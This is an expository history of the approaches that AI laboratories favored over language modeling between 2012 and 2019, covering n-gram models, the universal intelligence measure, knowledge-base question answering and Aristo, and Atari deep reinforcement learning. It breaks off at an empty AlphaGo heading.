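# The routes to general AI that laboratories favored over language modeling, 2012 to 2019

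## Language models and their rivals in 2012

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. The systems that now come closest grew out of language models, which assign probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. Between 2012 and 2019, few of the leading AI laboratories or their funders expected this. They mostly backed programs that learned to play games, groups of agents that trained against each other, robots, databases of facts, and systems that handled a single language task such as translation.

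In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, an annual computer vision contest for recognizing objects in photographs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. The winner became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, one of the three people who built it at the University of Toronto. Contestants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could offer five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

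Most vision researchers had believed that someone who understood the task had to design a vision system by hand. According to the prologue, a leading conference turned down a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded instead that learning beats programming on complicated tasks, given enough data and computation, and that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve their own results further.

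That was a strong case for training large networks on a great deal of data, but it left open which data and which task. Andrej Karpathy, who started out near Hinton's group in Toronto and later worked at OpenAI, described what came next in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. At first everyone trained a separate network for each task. Then, once vision seemed to be working, people began to ask about the other parts of the brain and about a complete agent that could act in the world. Language modeling had its own specialists at the time, but their work looked much more modest.

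### What language models were for

A language model gives a probability to any string of words. It works one word at a time, using the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_N) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · … · P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one word given all the earlier ones. The rule is exact, but the factors are hard to estimate because most long strings of words never appear in any training text.

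The standard language model in 2012 was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the last few words by counting how often sequences of words occur in the training text. A trigram model uses the previous two words. To estimate how likely "blue" is after "sky is", it divides the number of times "sky is blue" occurs by the number of times "sky is" occurs. Sequences that never occur would get a probability of zero, so a correction called smoothing moves a little probability to them from the sequences that do.

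*Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, Mikolov's 2012 doctoral thesis from Brno, gives simple examples of what models that count short word sequences miss. In "the sky above our heads is blue", the last word depends on "sky", five words back, but a four-gram model uses only "our heads is" to predict it. Training such a model on "party will be on Monday" and "party will be on Tuesday" also doesn't help it predict "Friday" in the same phrase. A recurrent neural network can reduce both problems. It carries a set of numbers forward from word to word, so much earlier words can affect the next prediction, and it can treat similar words similarly. In practice, it was difficult to train such a network to use very distant words.

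Engineers used these models inside other systems. A speech recognizer turns sound into a list of candidate sentences, and the language model helps to pick the most plausible one. A translation system does much the same with candidate translations. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, re-ranked the 100 best candidates for each sentence in a standard speech test built on the Wall Street Journal. Word error rate is the number of words that a recognizer gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words in the correct transcript. With an n-gram model, it was 13.5%. Adding one recurrent network lowered it to 11.7%, and adding three that kept learning during the test lowered it to 11.1%. Even a perfect ranking would have left an error rate of 6.1%, because the rest of the recognizer often failed to put the correct sentence on the list.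 Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues (2011), in *Recurrent neural network based language modeling in meeting recognition*, also re-ranked candidates, using models adapted to the material, and cut a meeting recognizer's error rate by a little more than one percentage point.

Gains of this size did not look like progress toward general intelligence. Mikolov conceded that even the best techniques rarely cut a recognizer's errors by more than a tenth, which users would hardly notice. The most complex recurrent models also took several weeks to train on 6.4 million words, while the n-gram models for a competing meeting recognizer used more than 1.3 billion. Many people in the field believed that better language models required only more text for the n-gram counts, and earlier research had found that the advantage of some more sophisticated methods shrank as the amount of text grew.

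The recurrent networks gave some reason to doubt this. Adding one lowered the error rate by 1.0 point with 200,000 words of training text, 1.1 points with a million, and 1.8 points with 6.4 million. Mikolov and colleagues thought more data might bring even larger gains. The last of the three networks was also bigger, so the larger gain may not be due to the data alone. According to the thesis, the advantage over n-grams grows with the data only if the network grows as well.

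There was also a theoretical case for language models as a route to AI, and Mikolov knew it well. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and found them far better at it than n-gram statistics. If understanding a text goes together with predicting it, then the quality of prediction measures understanding. Mikolov nonetheless called it "unrealistically hard" to build a model that would understand text as people do just by reading huge amounts of it, since people would probably fail at that themselves. This is close to the objection that text alone lacks grounding, a link between words and the things they refer to. A Microsoft test had 1,040 sentences, each with one missing word to be chosen from five options, so random guessing scores 20%. A good n-gram model scored 40%, Mikolov's best combination of recurrent models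 about 55%, and people 91%. Those models were trained on about 50 million words, so the gap to human performance gave little indication of what a far larger model with far more text might do. For the long run, Mikolov proposed a system that would learn language while observing a real or simulated world, and that would probably have to maximize some reward.

### Labels, facts and rewards

AlexNet was a success for supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labeled with the right answer. Each example pairs an input x, here a photograph, with a label y, here the name of an object. Training adjusts the network to raise the average of log P(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The same method works for language if someone supplies the pairs, such as a sentence and its translation or a question and its answer. It gives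 researchers a clear target and a score, but each task needs a new set of labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, had labeled the ImageNet photographs. A language model has almost the same training objective, with the next word in place of the label, and any text supplies the next word without anyone labeling it. Mikolov listed not needing annotated data among the advantages of recurrent language models.

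A knowledge base is a database of facts stored as relations between named things, such as capital_of(Paris, France). To answer a question from it, a system needs semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a formal query that a computer can execute. "Which country has Paris as its capital?" becomes a search for every x that makes capital_of(Paris, x) true. The answer is exact, anyone can trace it to a stored fact, and a query can chain several facts together. An n-gram model stores counts of word sequences, so it has none of these advantages. But a knowledge base can answer only from the relations that people or programs have put into it, and the parser has to handle all the ways of asking the same question.

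Reinforcement learning (RL) does without labeled answers. An agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical setting. At each step the agent finds the environment in some state, for instance a position on a chessboard, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of the discounted return as large as possible:

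G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps after r₁ counts for about 60% of its full value, and one a hundred steps after r₁ counts for less than 1%.

A reward, unlike a label, does not show which action would have been best. The agent has to find out by trying actions, and it gives up reward while it does so. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how far ahead one looks, and a fixed discount factor γ settles that by assumption.

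### A definition of intelligence built on reward

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who worked at research institutes in Switzerland and Australia, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

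Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

The symbol π stands for the agent, or more exactly for the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything it has seen and done so far. Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The cap on total reward removes the need for γ. Legg and Hutter disliked γ because any fixed value limits how far ahead the agent looks, and some task always requires looking further.

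K(μ) measures an environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The weights have to be unequal because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justified favoring simpler environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

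The formula gives a specialist a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, has a high V in one environment with a small weight and a low V almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and could never play decent chess, gets a higher Υ because it learns simple patterns in many environments. Knowledge alone doesn't raise the score either. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge, and require that an agent be able to use what it knows for some purpose. Anyone who accepts the definition would naturally study agents that learn to act in many different environments.

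Language has no special place in this scheme. People can tell each other what the goal is, but Legg and Hutter thought it too strong to assume that an agent understands language. Explaining a task to a dog, for example, is of little use, whereas a reward signal does not require the agent to understand language. They also discussed text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to text prediction, as a rival test of intelligence. They granted that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, but reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. They themselves objected to tests without interaction because they thought success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

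The definition has weaknesses, some of which Legg and Hutter raised themselves. No program can compute K exactly, so a practical test can only approximate Υ, and the ranking of two agents can depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection concerns how the formula weights environments, not its use of many environments. A more serious problem for choosing between research routes is that the definition assumes reward and action from the start. Legg and Hutter reported being told that they had merely described reinforcement learning. They answered that the formula does follow fairly easily for those who already consider that framework the most general one, "and not everybody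 does". The formula also does not restrict how the agent works internally. An agent that had learned most of what it knew from text could score as well as one that had learned everything from reward, so the definition supports testing agents in many environments more than it supports training them there from scratch.

### The laboratories

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test. Legg, who had co-written the definition, listed his affiliation on the paper as DeepMind Technologies, a London company he had founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. DeepMind became one of the main laboratories of the following years.

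Three more laboratories opened after AlexNet. Facebook set up Facebook AI Research in December 2013 under LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014 as a nonprofit. Much of its early work was on programs that could read, store knowledge and reason with it. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015, also as a nonprofit, with Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team as research director. From 2016, it planned to measure its progress by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments.

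## Knowledge bases and semantic parsing, 2012 to 2019

In January 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. The match aired a month later and made headlines around the world. The clues covered history, science, films and wordplay, and Watson had no access to the web. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that a computer had answered a broad range of questions better than human experts. Building a machine with enough stored facts and a good way to find the right one now seemed a plausible route to understanding questions in general.

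Watson searched mostly text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, along with some databases. For each clue, it produced several hundred candidate answers and scored each one against further evidence. It pressed the buzzer only if it had enough confidence in the best candidate. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) also reports tests of two much simpler systems, one that only searched text and one that only looked for answers in databases. The database system's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right, but it found matches for few clues. Watson itself could answer fewer than 2% of clues by simply looking up the answer in a database. The clues involved so many different relations that even reliably detecting the most common ones in Freebase, a large public knowledge base, would have helped with at most about a quarter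 of the clues.

Watson's win was therefore weaker evidence for knowledge bases than for searching text. But the answers that did come from the databases were trustworthy, which suggested collecting more facts and getting better at translating questions into queries.

In May 2012, Google added the Knowledge Graph, a knowledge base partly built on Freebase and Wikipedia, to its search engine. According to Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, it held more than 500 million objects and more than 3.5 billion facts about them and the relationships between them. Until then, the search engine had essentially matched keywords, so it treated "taj mahal" as two words. The Knowledge Graph had separate entries for the monument and the musician of that name, an approach Google summed up as "things, not strings". It also linked related entries, such as Marie Curie's to those of her husband and a daughter,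 both of whom had also won Nobel Prizes. Google called the Knowledge Graph a first step toward search that "understands the world a bit more like people do".

### From a question to a query

A semantic parser can turn "Which states border Texas?" into a query in a few steps. It first matches words to items in the knowledge base: "Texas" to the entity Texas, "states" to the set of all US states, and "border" to the relation Borders. It can skip "which". Then it combines the pieces into a logical form, an expression with an exact meaning:

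Type.USState ⊓ Borders.Texas

Borders.Texas stands for everything that borders Texas. If the knowledge base covers Mexico, that includes four Mexican states as well as New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana. The symbol ⊓ keeps only the items that belong to both sets, which removes the Mexican states. A program then rewrites the logical form in a database language such as SPARQL. In simplified form, the query is:

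SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x type USState . ?x borders Texas }

The database returns every x that meets both conditions, here the four US states that border Texas. Putting count( ) around the logical form changes the question to "How many states border Texas?" Replacing Texas with another logical form lets the database answer questions about the neighbors of Texas's neighbors, even if nobody has written those answers down.

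The hard part is turning the words into the right logical form. Researchers usually trained semantic parsers on questions that experts had paired with logical forms. Liang, Jordan and Klein considered these labels too expensive and trained a parser on questions and answers alone. Anyone who knows which states border Texas can write down that question and its answer without learning a formal language. The training program then has to work out which logical form could have led to the answer.

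### Learning from answers alone

Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, applied this idea to all of Freebase, partly with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Freebase by then had 41 million entities, 19,000 kinds of properties and 596 million facts. Their system, SEMPRE, generates many candidate parses for each question and gives each one a probability with a log-linear model:

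p(d | x) = exp(φ(x, d) · θ) / Σ exp(φ(x, d′) · θ), with the sum running over every candidate parse d′

Here x is the question and d is a parse, meaning a logical form together with the steps that built it. φ(x, d) is a list of numbers that describe the parse, such as how well a phrase fits the relation chosen for it. θ is a list of weights, one for each number. A parse's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

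Training chooses the weights that make this quantity as large as possible:

O(θ) = Σᵢ log [ Σ p(d | xᵢ) ], with the inner sum running over the parses of question xᵢ that yield its correct answer yᵢ

Suppose the parser finds three candidates for the Texas question. The first, "states that border Texas", has a score of 1. The second, "states that Texas borders", gives the same answer and has a score of 0. The third omits the restriction to US states and has a score of 2. Their probabilities are about 24%, 9% and 67%, so the two parses with the right answer total 33%. Training changes the weights to raise that total, and nobody has to label which of the two parses is correct. Training can also raise the probability of a bad parse that happens to give the right answer. If someone died in the city where they were born, "place of death" correctly answers a question about their birthplace. The parser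 needs questions about other people's birthplaces to learn the difference.

SEMPRE also needs good candidate parses to score. Berant and colleagues used 15 million statements from web pages to link phrases to relations. "Born in" often connects the same pairs, such as Obama and Honolulu, as Freebase's PlaceOfBirth, so the two probably match. When a question barely indicates the relation, as in "What government does Chile have?", SEMPRE tries every relation that could connect a country to a form of government, a step they called bridging. The size of the answer also helps identify the right parse. People usually ask questions that have an answer, so a parse that returns nothing is probably wrong. Without features for answer size, accuracy on their development questions fell from 32.9% to 28.0%.

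On an existing set of 917 questions, SEMPRE got 62% right, compared with 59% for a parser trained on full logical forms. People had written many of those questions with particular Freebase properties in mind, so Berant and colleagues collected a more natural set, WebQuestions. They started with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and used Google's search suggestions to find related questions, repeating this until they had a million. They sent 100,000 of them to workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned three cents per question. The final set has 5,810 questions on which at least two workers gave the same answer.

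Scores on WebQuestions rose quickly. SEMPRE scored 31.4%, against 26.9% for a version without its main innovations, on a measure that gives partial credit when only part of a list is correct. Another system reached 42.0% in 2014. The next year, a Microsoft Research system described in *Semantic Parsing via Staged Query Graph Generation* (Yih, Chang and colleagues, 2015) reached 52.5%. It built the query step by step as a small graph and consulted the knowledge base from the start, which ruled out many wrong queries early. The part that dealt with wording was already learned, using a neural network to judge how well a question matched a chain of relations.

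### Where the route broke

The WebQuestions scores did not reflect one of the largest problems, which was that Freebase lacked many facts. Workers could answer only from the Freebase page about the person or thing in the question, and they marked questions that the page could not answer, so the benchmark mostly tested whether a parser could find facts that Freebase had. West, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering*, found that over 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 99% had no recorded ethnicity. Even a perfect parser could not have used Freebase to say where most people in it were born. They proposed filling the gaps by putting questions to a search engine and extracting answers from the results, which made the knowledge base depend on text again.

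Ordinary phrasing made questions hard to parse even when Freebase contained the answer. The question "What music did Beethoven compose?" matched the property MusicGenre, which shares only the word "music" with the question. "What did Charles Babbage make?" fits so many relations between a person and a thing that SEMPRE chose the wrong one. It returned Walt Disney's place of death when asked where he lived before he died. Freebase also could not express the best answers to some questions. Workers asked what James Madison was most famous for picked "President of the United States" because writing the Bill of Rights was not among the options.

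For each new subject, someone had to define the relations and enter the facts, and the parser had to learn how people asked about them. Even SEMPRE, which was meant to reduce manual work, used 17 handwritten rules for question words. On the set of 917 questions, it also relied on a hand-made list of 1,100 names. When it had to choose among all 41 million entities, it more often misidentified the one a question referred to. Programs could collect relations from the web automatically, but Berant and colleagues objected that the resulting facts were noisy and that the same relation appeared under many different wordings. Chaining facts together was one of the main attractions of semantic parsing, but it was unreliable with facts collected this way.

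Paul Allen had wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a store of knowledge that could answer questions about science, and had paid to test the limits of entering that knowledge by hand. In a 2003 pilot, experts encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and the questions at the end of the chapter. Its successor, Project Halo, built tools that let experts enter knowledge faster. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project still could not acquire textbook knowledge reliably at scale or handle questions in ordinary English.

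### Aristo takes a science exam

The Allen Institute for AI relaunched the effort as Project Aristo and changed most of the plan. Aristo had to acquire most of its knowledge automatically, rely on machine learning, and answer questions exactly as the examiners had written them. It started with New York State's Regents exams in elementary school science and later moved on to the 8th grade exams, which students take at about 13 or 14. One question was what would best separate iron filings from black pepper. To answer it reliably, a system needs to know that magnets attract iron and have some idea of what a mixture is and what pepper is like.

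In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), Ernest Davis questioned whether exams were a good target, because they do not test what is obvious to people. An AI system could lack that knowledge and still pass. Davis nevertheless expected work on science exams to teach researchers more than Watson had.

From October 2015 to February 2016, the institute held a public contest with 8th-grade multiple-choice questions and $80,000 in prizes. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The best of 780 teams scored 59.31%, and the next two came within about a percentage point. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, reported that all three winners got most of their benefit from searching text. The top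 entrant, Chaim Linhart, estimated that search alone could reach 55%. All three thought reaching 80% would take deeper reasoning about meaning, combined with scientific knowledge.

In September 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on 119 Regents questions for 8th grade that neither the system nor its developers had seen. It also scored 83.5% on questions for 12th grade, the last year of high school. Aristo by then consisted of eight programs, called solvers, and a further program that combined their answers. Two of the solvers used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in missing words. Their developers had pre-trained them on large amounts of general text. Clark and colleagues then fine-tuned them, which means that they trained them further on exam questions. Clark and colleagues also tested the solvers separately, leaving out one that applied to only a few questions:

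| Solver | How it chooses an answer | 8th grade (%) | 12th grade (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IR | Searches for a sentence that contains the answer | 66.6 | 41.2 |
| PMI | Measures how often words occur together | 69.1 | 47.0 |
| ACME | Links question and answer through scientific terms | 67.7 | 41.6 |
| TupleInference | Connects facts extracted from text | 61.4 | 35.4 |
| Multee | Judges whether retrieved sentences imply the answer | 68.9 | 56.0 |
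| AristoBERT | Uses fine-tuned BERT models | 86.6 | 75.5 |
| AristoRoBERTa | Uses fine-tuned RoBERTa models | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| Full Aristo system | Combines the solvers | 91.6 | 83.5 |

Most of Aristo's success came from the pre-trained language models. AristoRoBERTa alone answered 105 of the 119 8th-grade questions correctly, and adding all the other solvers raised the total to 109. The best solver that used neither BERT nor RoBERTa scored 19 points lower than AristoRoBERTa. TupleInference, the solver most like a knowledge base, scored lowest on both exams. It searched 263,000 extracted facts, such as that the Moon orbits planets, for the set that best connected a question to an answer.

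Clark and colleagues helped the language models by fine-tuning them on about 88,000 reading comprehension questions from Chinese schools and about 9,000 science questions, and by giving them up to ten relevant sentences that the IR solver had found. The separate scores don't show how well the five older solvers would have done together. The rise from 59% to 92% also exaggerates three years of progress, because the two scores come from different questions. Even the simple IR solver did better on the Regents exam than the contest's winner had done on the contest's questions.

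Clark and colleagues checked whether the models relied on a shortcut. A version of AristoRoBERTa that was given only the answer options, without the question, scored 38% on the 8th-grade exam, so it usually needed the question. They also added four options to each question, chosen to confuse the model. Even after training on such questions, its score across all the test sets fell from 69% to 60%. For example, it had correctly named the condition of the air outdoors as "weather", but with the extra options it chose "gradient". The test also left out exam questions that had diagrams or required a written answer.

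Even with these limits, the result undermined the winners' 2016 prediction, because a fine-tuned language model with some retrieved text had scored above 80% without a formal representation of scientific knowledge. Clark and colleagues concluded that the system had learned something about language and the world, but they couldn't say how far it was reasoning because they lacked a precise enough definition of reasoning.

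### Language models as stores of facts

Aristo's language models could use retrieved text, so its exam scores do not show how many facts the models had stored. In the same month, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook AI Research and University College London, measured this directly. Its test, LAMA, turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model passed if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 options, without fine-tuning or text to search. LAMA drew on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public knowledge base, as well as common-sense statements and 305 rewritten quiz questions. All the answers were single words.

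"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) compared the language model BERT with a knowledge base built automatically by a relation extractor, a program that finds facts in sentences. The paper made the extractor's job easier by giving it sentences known to contain the facts and helping it match names. On about 5,500 facts about births and deaths, the larger version of BERT had an average first-answer accuracy of 10.5%, compared with 7.6% for the extracted knowledge base. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, the scores were 32.3% and 33.8%. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% on this second set.

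The results varied widely by kind of fact. For relations with a single answer in each direction, such as a country and its capital, BERT scored 74.5% and the extracted knowledge base 10.0%. For relations with many possible answers in each direction, BERT scored 24.3% and the knowledge base 36.7%. BERT got only 1.4% of birth dates right. On the quiz questions, it scored 17.4%, while DrQA, a trained question-answering system that searched Wikipedia, scored 37.5%. The gap was much smaller when a right answer anywhere in the top ten counted, with BERT at 57.1% and DrQA at 63.5%.

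Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a knowledge base that a relation extraction program had built from text, rather than one that people had checked. The 34,000 facts used in the comparison came from Wikidata, so a correct query to Wikidata would have returned all of them. BERT's advantage was that nobody had to define relations, label examples or enter facts. When they gave the relation extractor about 100 million more words of Wikipedia text, its results did not improve significantly. They suggested that language models trained on ever more text might become an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

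They also warned that BERT might get answers right for the wrong reasons, for instance because two names often occur together. Later tests supported the warning. *K-Adapter* (2020) explains that other researchers removed questions a model could answer from a name alone, for example by guessing that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. In *CoLAKE* (2020), removing such questions cut the smaller BERT's score on births and deaths from 11.4% to 5.7%, and its score on the broader set from 32.5% to 23.3%.

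The original scores were also too low because Petroni and colleagues used one fixed wording for each relation, and a model that failed with one wording might succeed with another. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later experiments in which more varied wordings raised BERT's scores significantly. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) reports that supplying relevant passages also helped, without further training. An ordinary search system found the passages, so the model no longer had to store every fact.

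## Deep reinforcement learning from Atari to AlphaGo, 2013 to 2016

DeepMind wanted programs that learned what they needed instead of looking it up in a store of facts, and it started with games for the Atari 2600, an early home video game console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned seven of these games from the screen image and the score. The program beat every earlier learning program on six of them and an expert human player on three.

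In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses an agent's actions or estimates their value. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had used a similar approach to learn backgammon by playing against itself, and became better than the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead a player into many different positions. Other work showed that a neural network's estimates could grow without limit during this kind of training. Most researchers therefore kept to simpler formulas, which needed people to design good descriptions of each situation.

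### How the deep Q-network learns

DeepMind called its program the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, presented the best-known version in *Nature* in February 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind.

The console produces 60 color pictures per second. DQN shrinks them to gray images of 84 by 84 pixels and combines four recent ones as input, because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The pixels go into a convolutional network, the same type as AlexNet. The network has one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. Each output estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its full value.

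DQN takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it picks one at random in case another action is better. Training starts with ε at 1, so every action is random at first, and ε falls to 0.1 over the first million frames.

Nobody tells DQN what the right values are. It uses Q-learning, an older method that builds a training target from the agent's own later estimates. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings immediately plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards:

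y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over every action a′

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and y is the target. If the game ends, y is just r. Training adjusts the network to make (y − Q(s, a))² smaller.

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose DQN estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. It moves left, the ball knocks out a brick, and the reward is 1. On the next screen, its estimates are 1.5 for left, 2.0 for staying put and 1.2 for right. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, so the old estimate was 0.98 too low. A program that kept its estimates in a table and corrected a tenth of each error would raise this one to 2.098. If moving left was still the best choice on the first screen, an earlier move that led there with no reward would then get a target of 0.99 × 2.098, or about 2.08. Credit for the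 brick thus passes back to the moves that set it up.

A table would need a separate entry for every possible screen. When a network changes its weights to correct one estimate, its estimates for similar screens change too. DQN can therefore play from screens it has never seen, but one correction can make many other estimates less accurate. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways.

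DQN stores its last million frames of experience in a replay memory. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. DQN trains on small random batches of these records rather than on its latest experience. Successive moments of a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would keep teaching the network the same thing. The agent's current habits also determine what it sees. If it prefers moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and a switch to the right would suddenly change the training data. Random batches reduce this problem by mixing experience from old and new habits. The memory also lets DQN use each record many times.

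The other was a target network. In the Breakout example, raising the value of one screen from 2.0 to 2.098 will probably raise the values for the next screen too, because the two look so alike. That raises the target, so the estimate can keep rising. DQN therefore calculates the targets with an older copy of its network, which it replaces only every so often. When Mnih and colleagues switched off each of these parts in turn, performance suffered. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described the loss without the replay memory as severe.

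### The results on 49 games

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on 49 games, for about 38 days of playing time each. They chose its settings through informal trials on five games, then used the same settings for all 49. During training, they counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1, because scoring scales varied widely between games. DQN therefore could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

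DQN outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with a person, Mnih and colleagues used a scale on which random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100:

normalized score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

DQN scored above 75, the paper's threshold for human-level play, on 29 games. A score of 100 matched the human tester, but this was well short of the best that people can do, because the tester had practiced each game for only about two hours and played without sound. DQN did well at boxing, car racing and shooting games, among others. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where the ball destroyed many of them without further help. DQN scored 401.2 points in Breakout, compared with 31.8 for the tester, according to *Nature DQN*, a summary of the paper.

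However, each game had its own network, trained from scratch, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. It was also unclear how much of the success came from learning. A convolutional network has some useful assumptions built in, for instance that an object stays the same wherever it appears on the screen. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built similar assumptions into a simple linear method, with one set of features for all the games, and described the result as state-of-the-art play without a deep network.

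### Why DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge

DQN's final score was 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a series of rooms full of traps. The player earns no points until picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, get down another ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. A fall or contact with the skull is fatal.

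This is a case of sparse reward, a reward so rare that random trial and error almost never finds it. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain the difficulty by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. If random play got through each of five stages one time in ten, it would reach the key one time in 100,000. They found that random actions in the real game earn a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN acted mostly at random only early in its training, so it probably had very few chances to see the reward. Until DQN sees a reward, r is always 0, and if the estimates are also near 0, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0, so the network learns nothing from the update.

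Many Atari games were easy to explore. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) sorts the games by how hard they are to explore. In games such as Space Invaders, an agent that makes occasional random moves can find a high-scoring way to play. In a few, including Kung-Fu Master, such an agent can maximize its score without achieving the game's stated objective. High Atari scores were therefore weaker evidence of general problem solving than they appeared.

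Later researchers made progress on Montezuma's Revenge by adding guidance that the game's score did not provide. Some rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, which brought the best score to 6,600. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent received instructions in English and extra reward for carrying them out. It left the first room and averaged 400 points, while a standard agent scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. Salimans and Chen recorded one human-played game and started their agent just before a reward near the end of the recording. Each time the agent mastered the game from that point, they moved the starting point further back. It eventually scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, though its average fell to about 10,000 when they made it randomly repeat some actions.

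Agents continued to do poorly on the hardest games for years while average scores rose. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, explain how an average can hide this. An agent that scores 500 on eight games, 200 on four and 0 on eight averages 240, while a more general agent that scores 150 on all twenty averages only 150. Their agent, Agent57, was the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

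### AlphaGo

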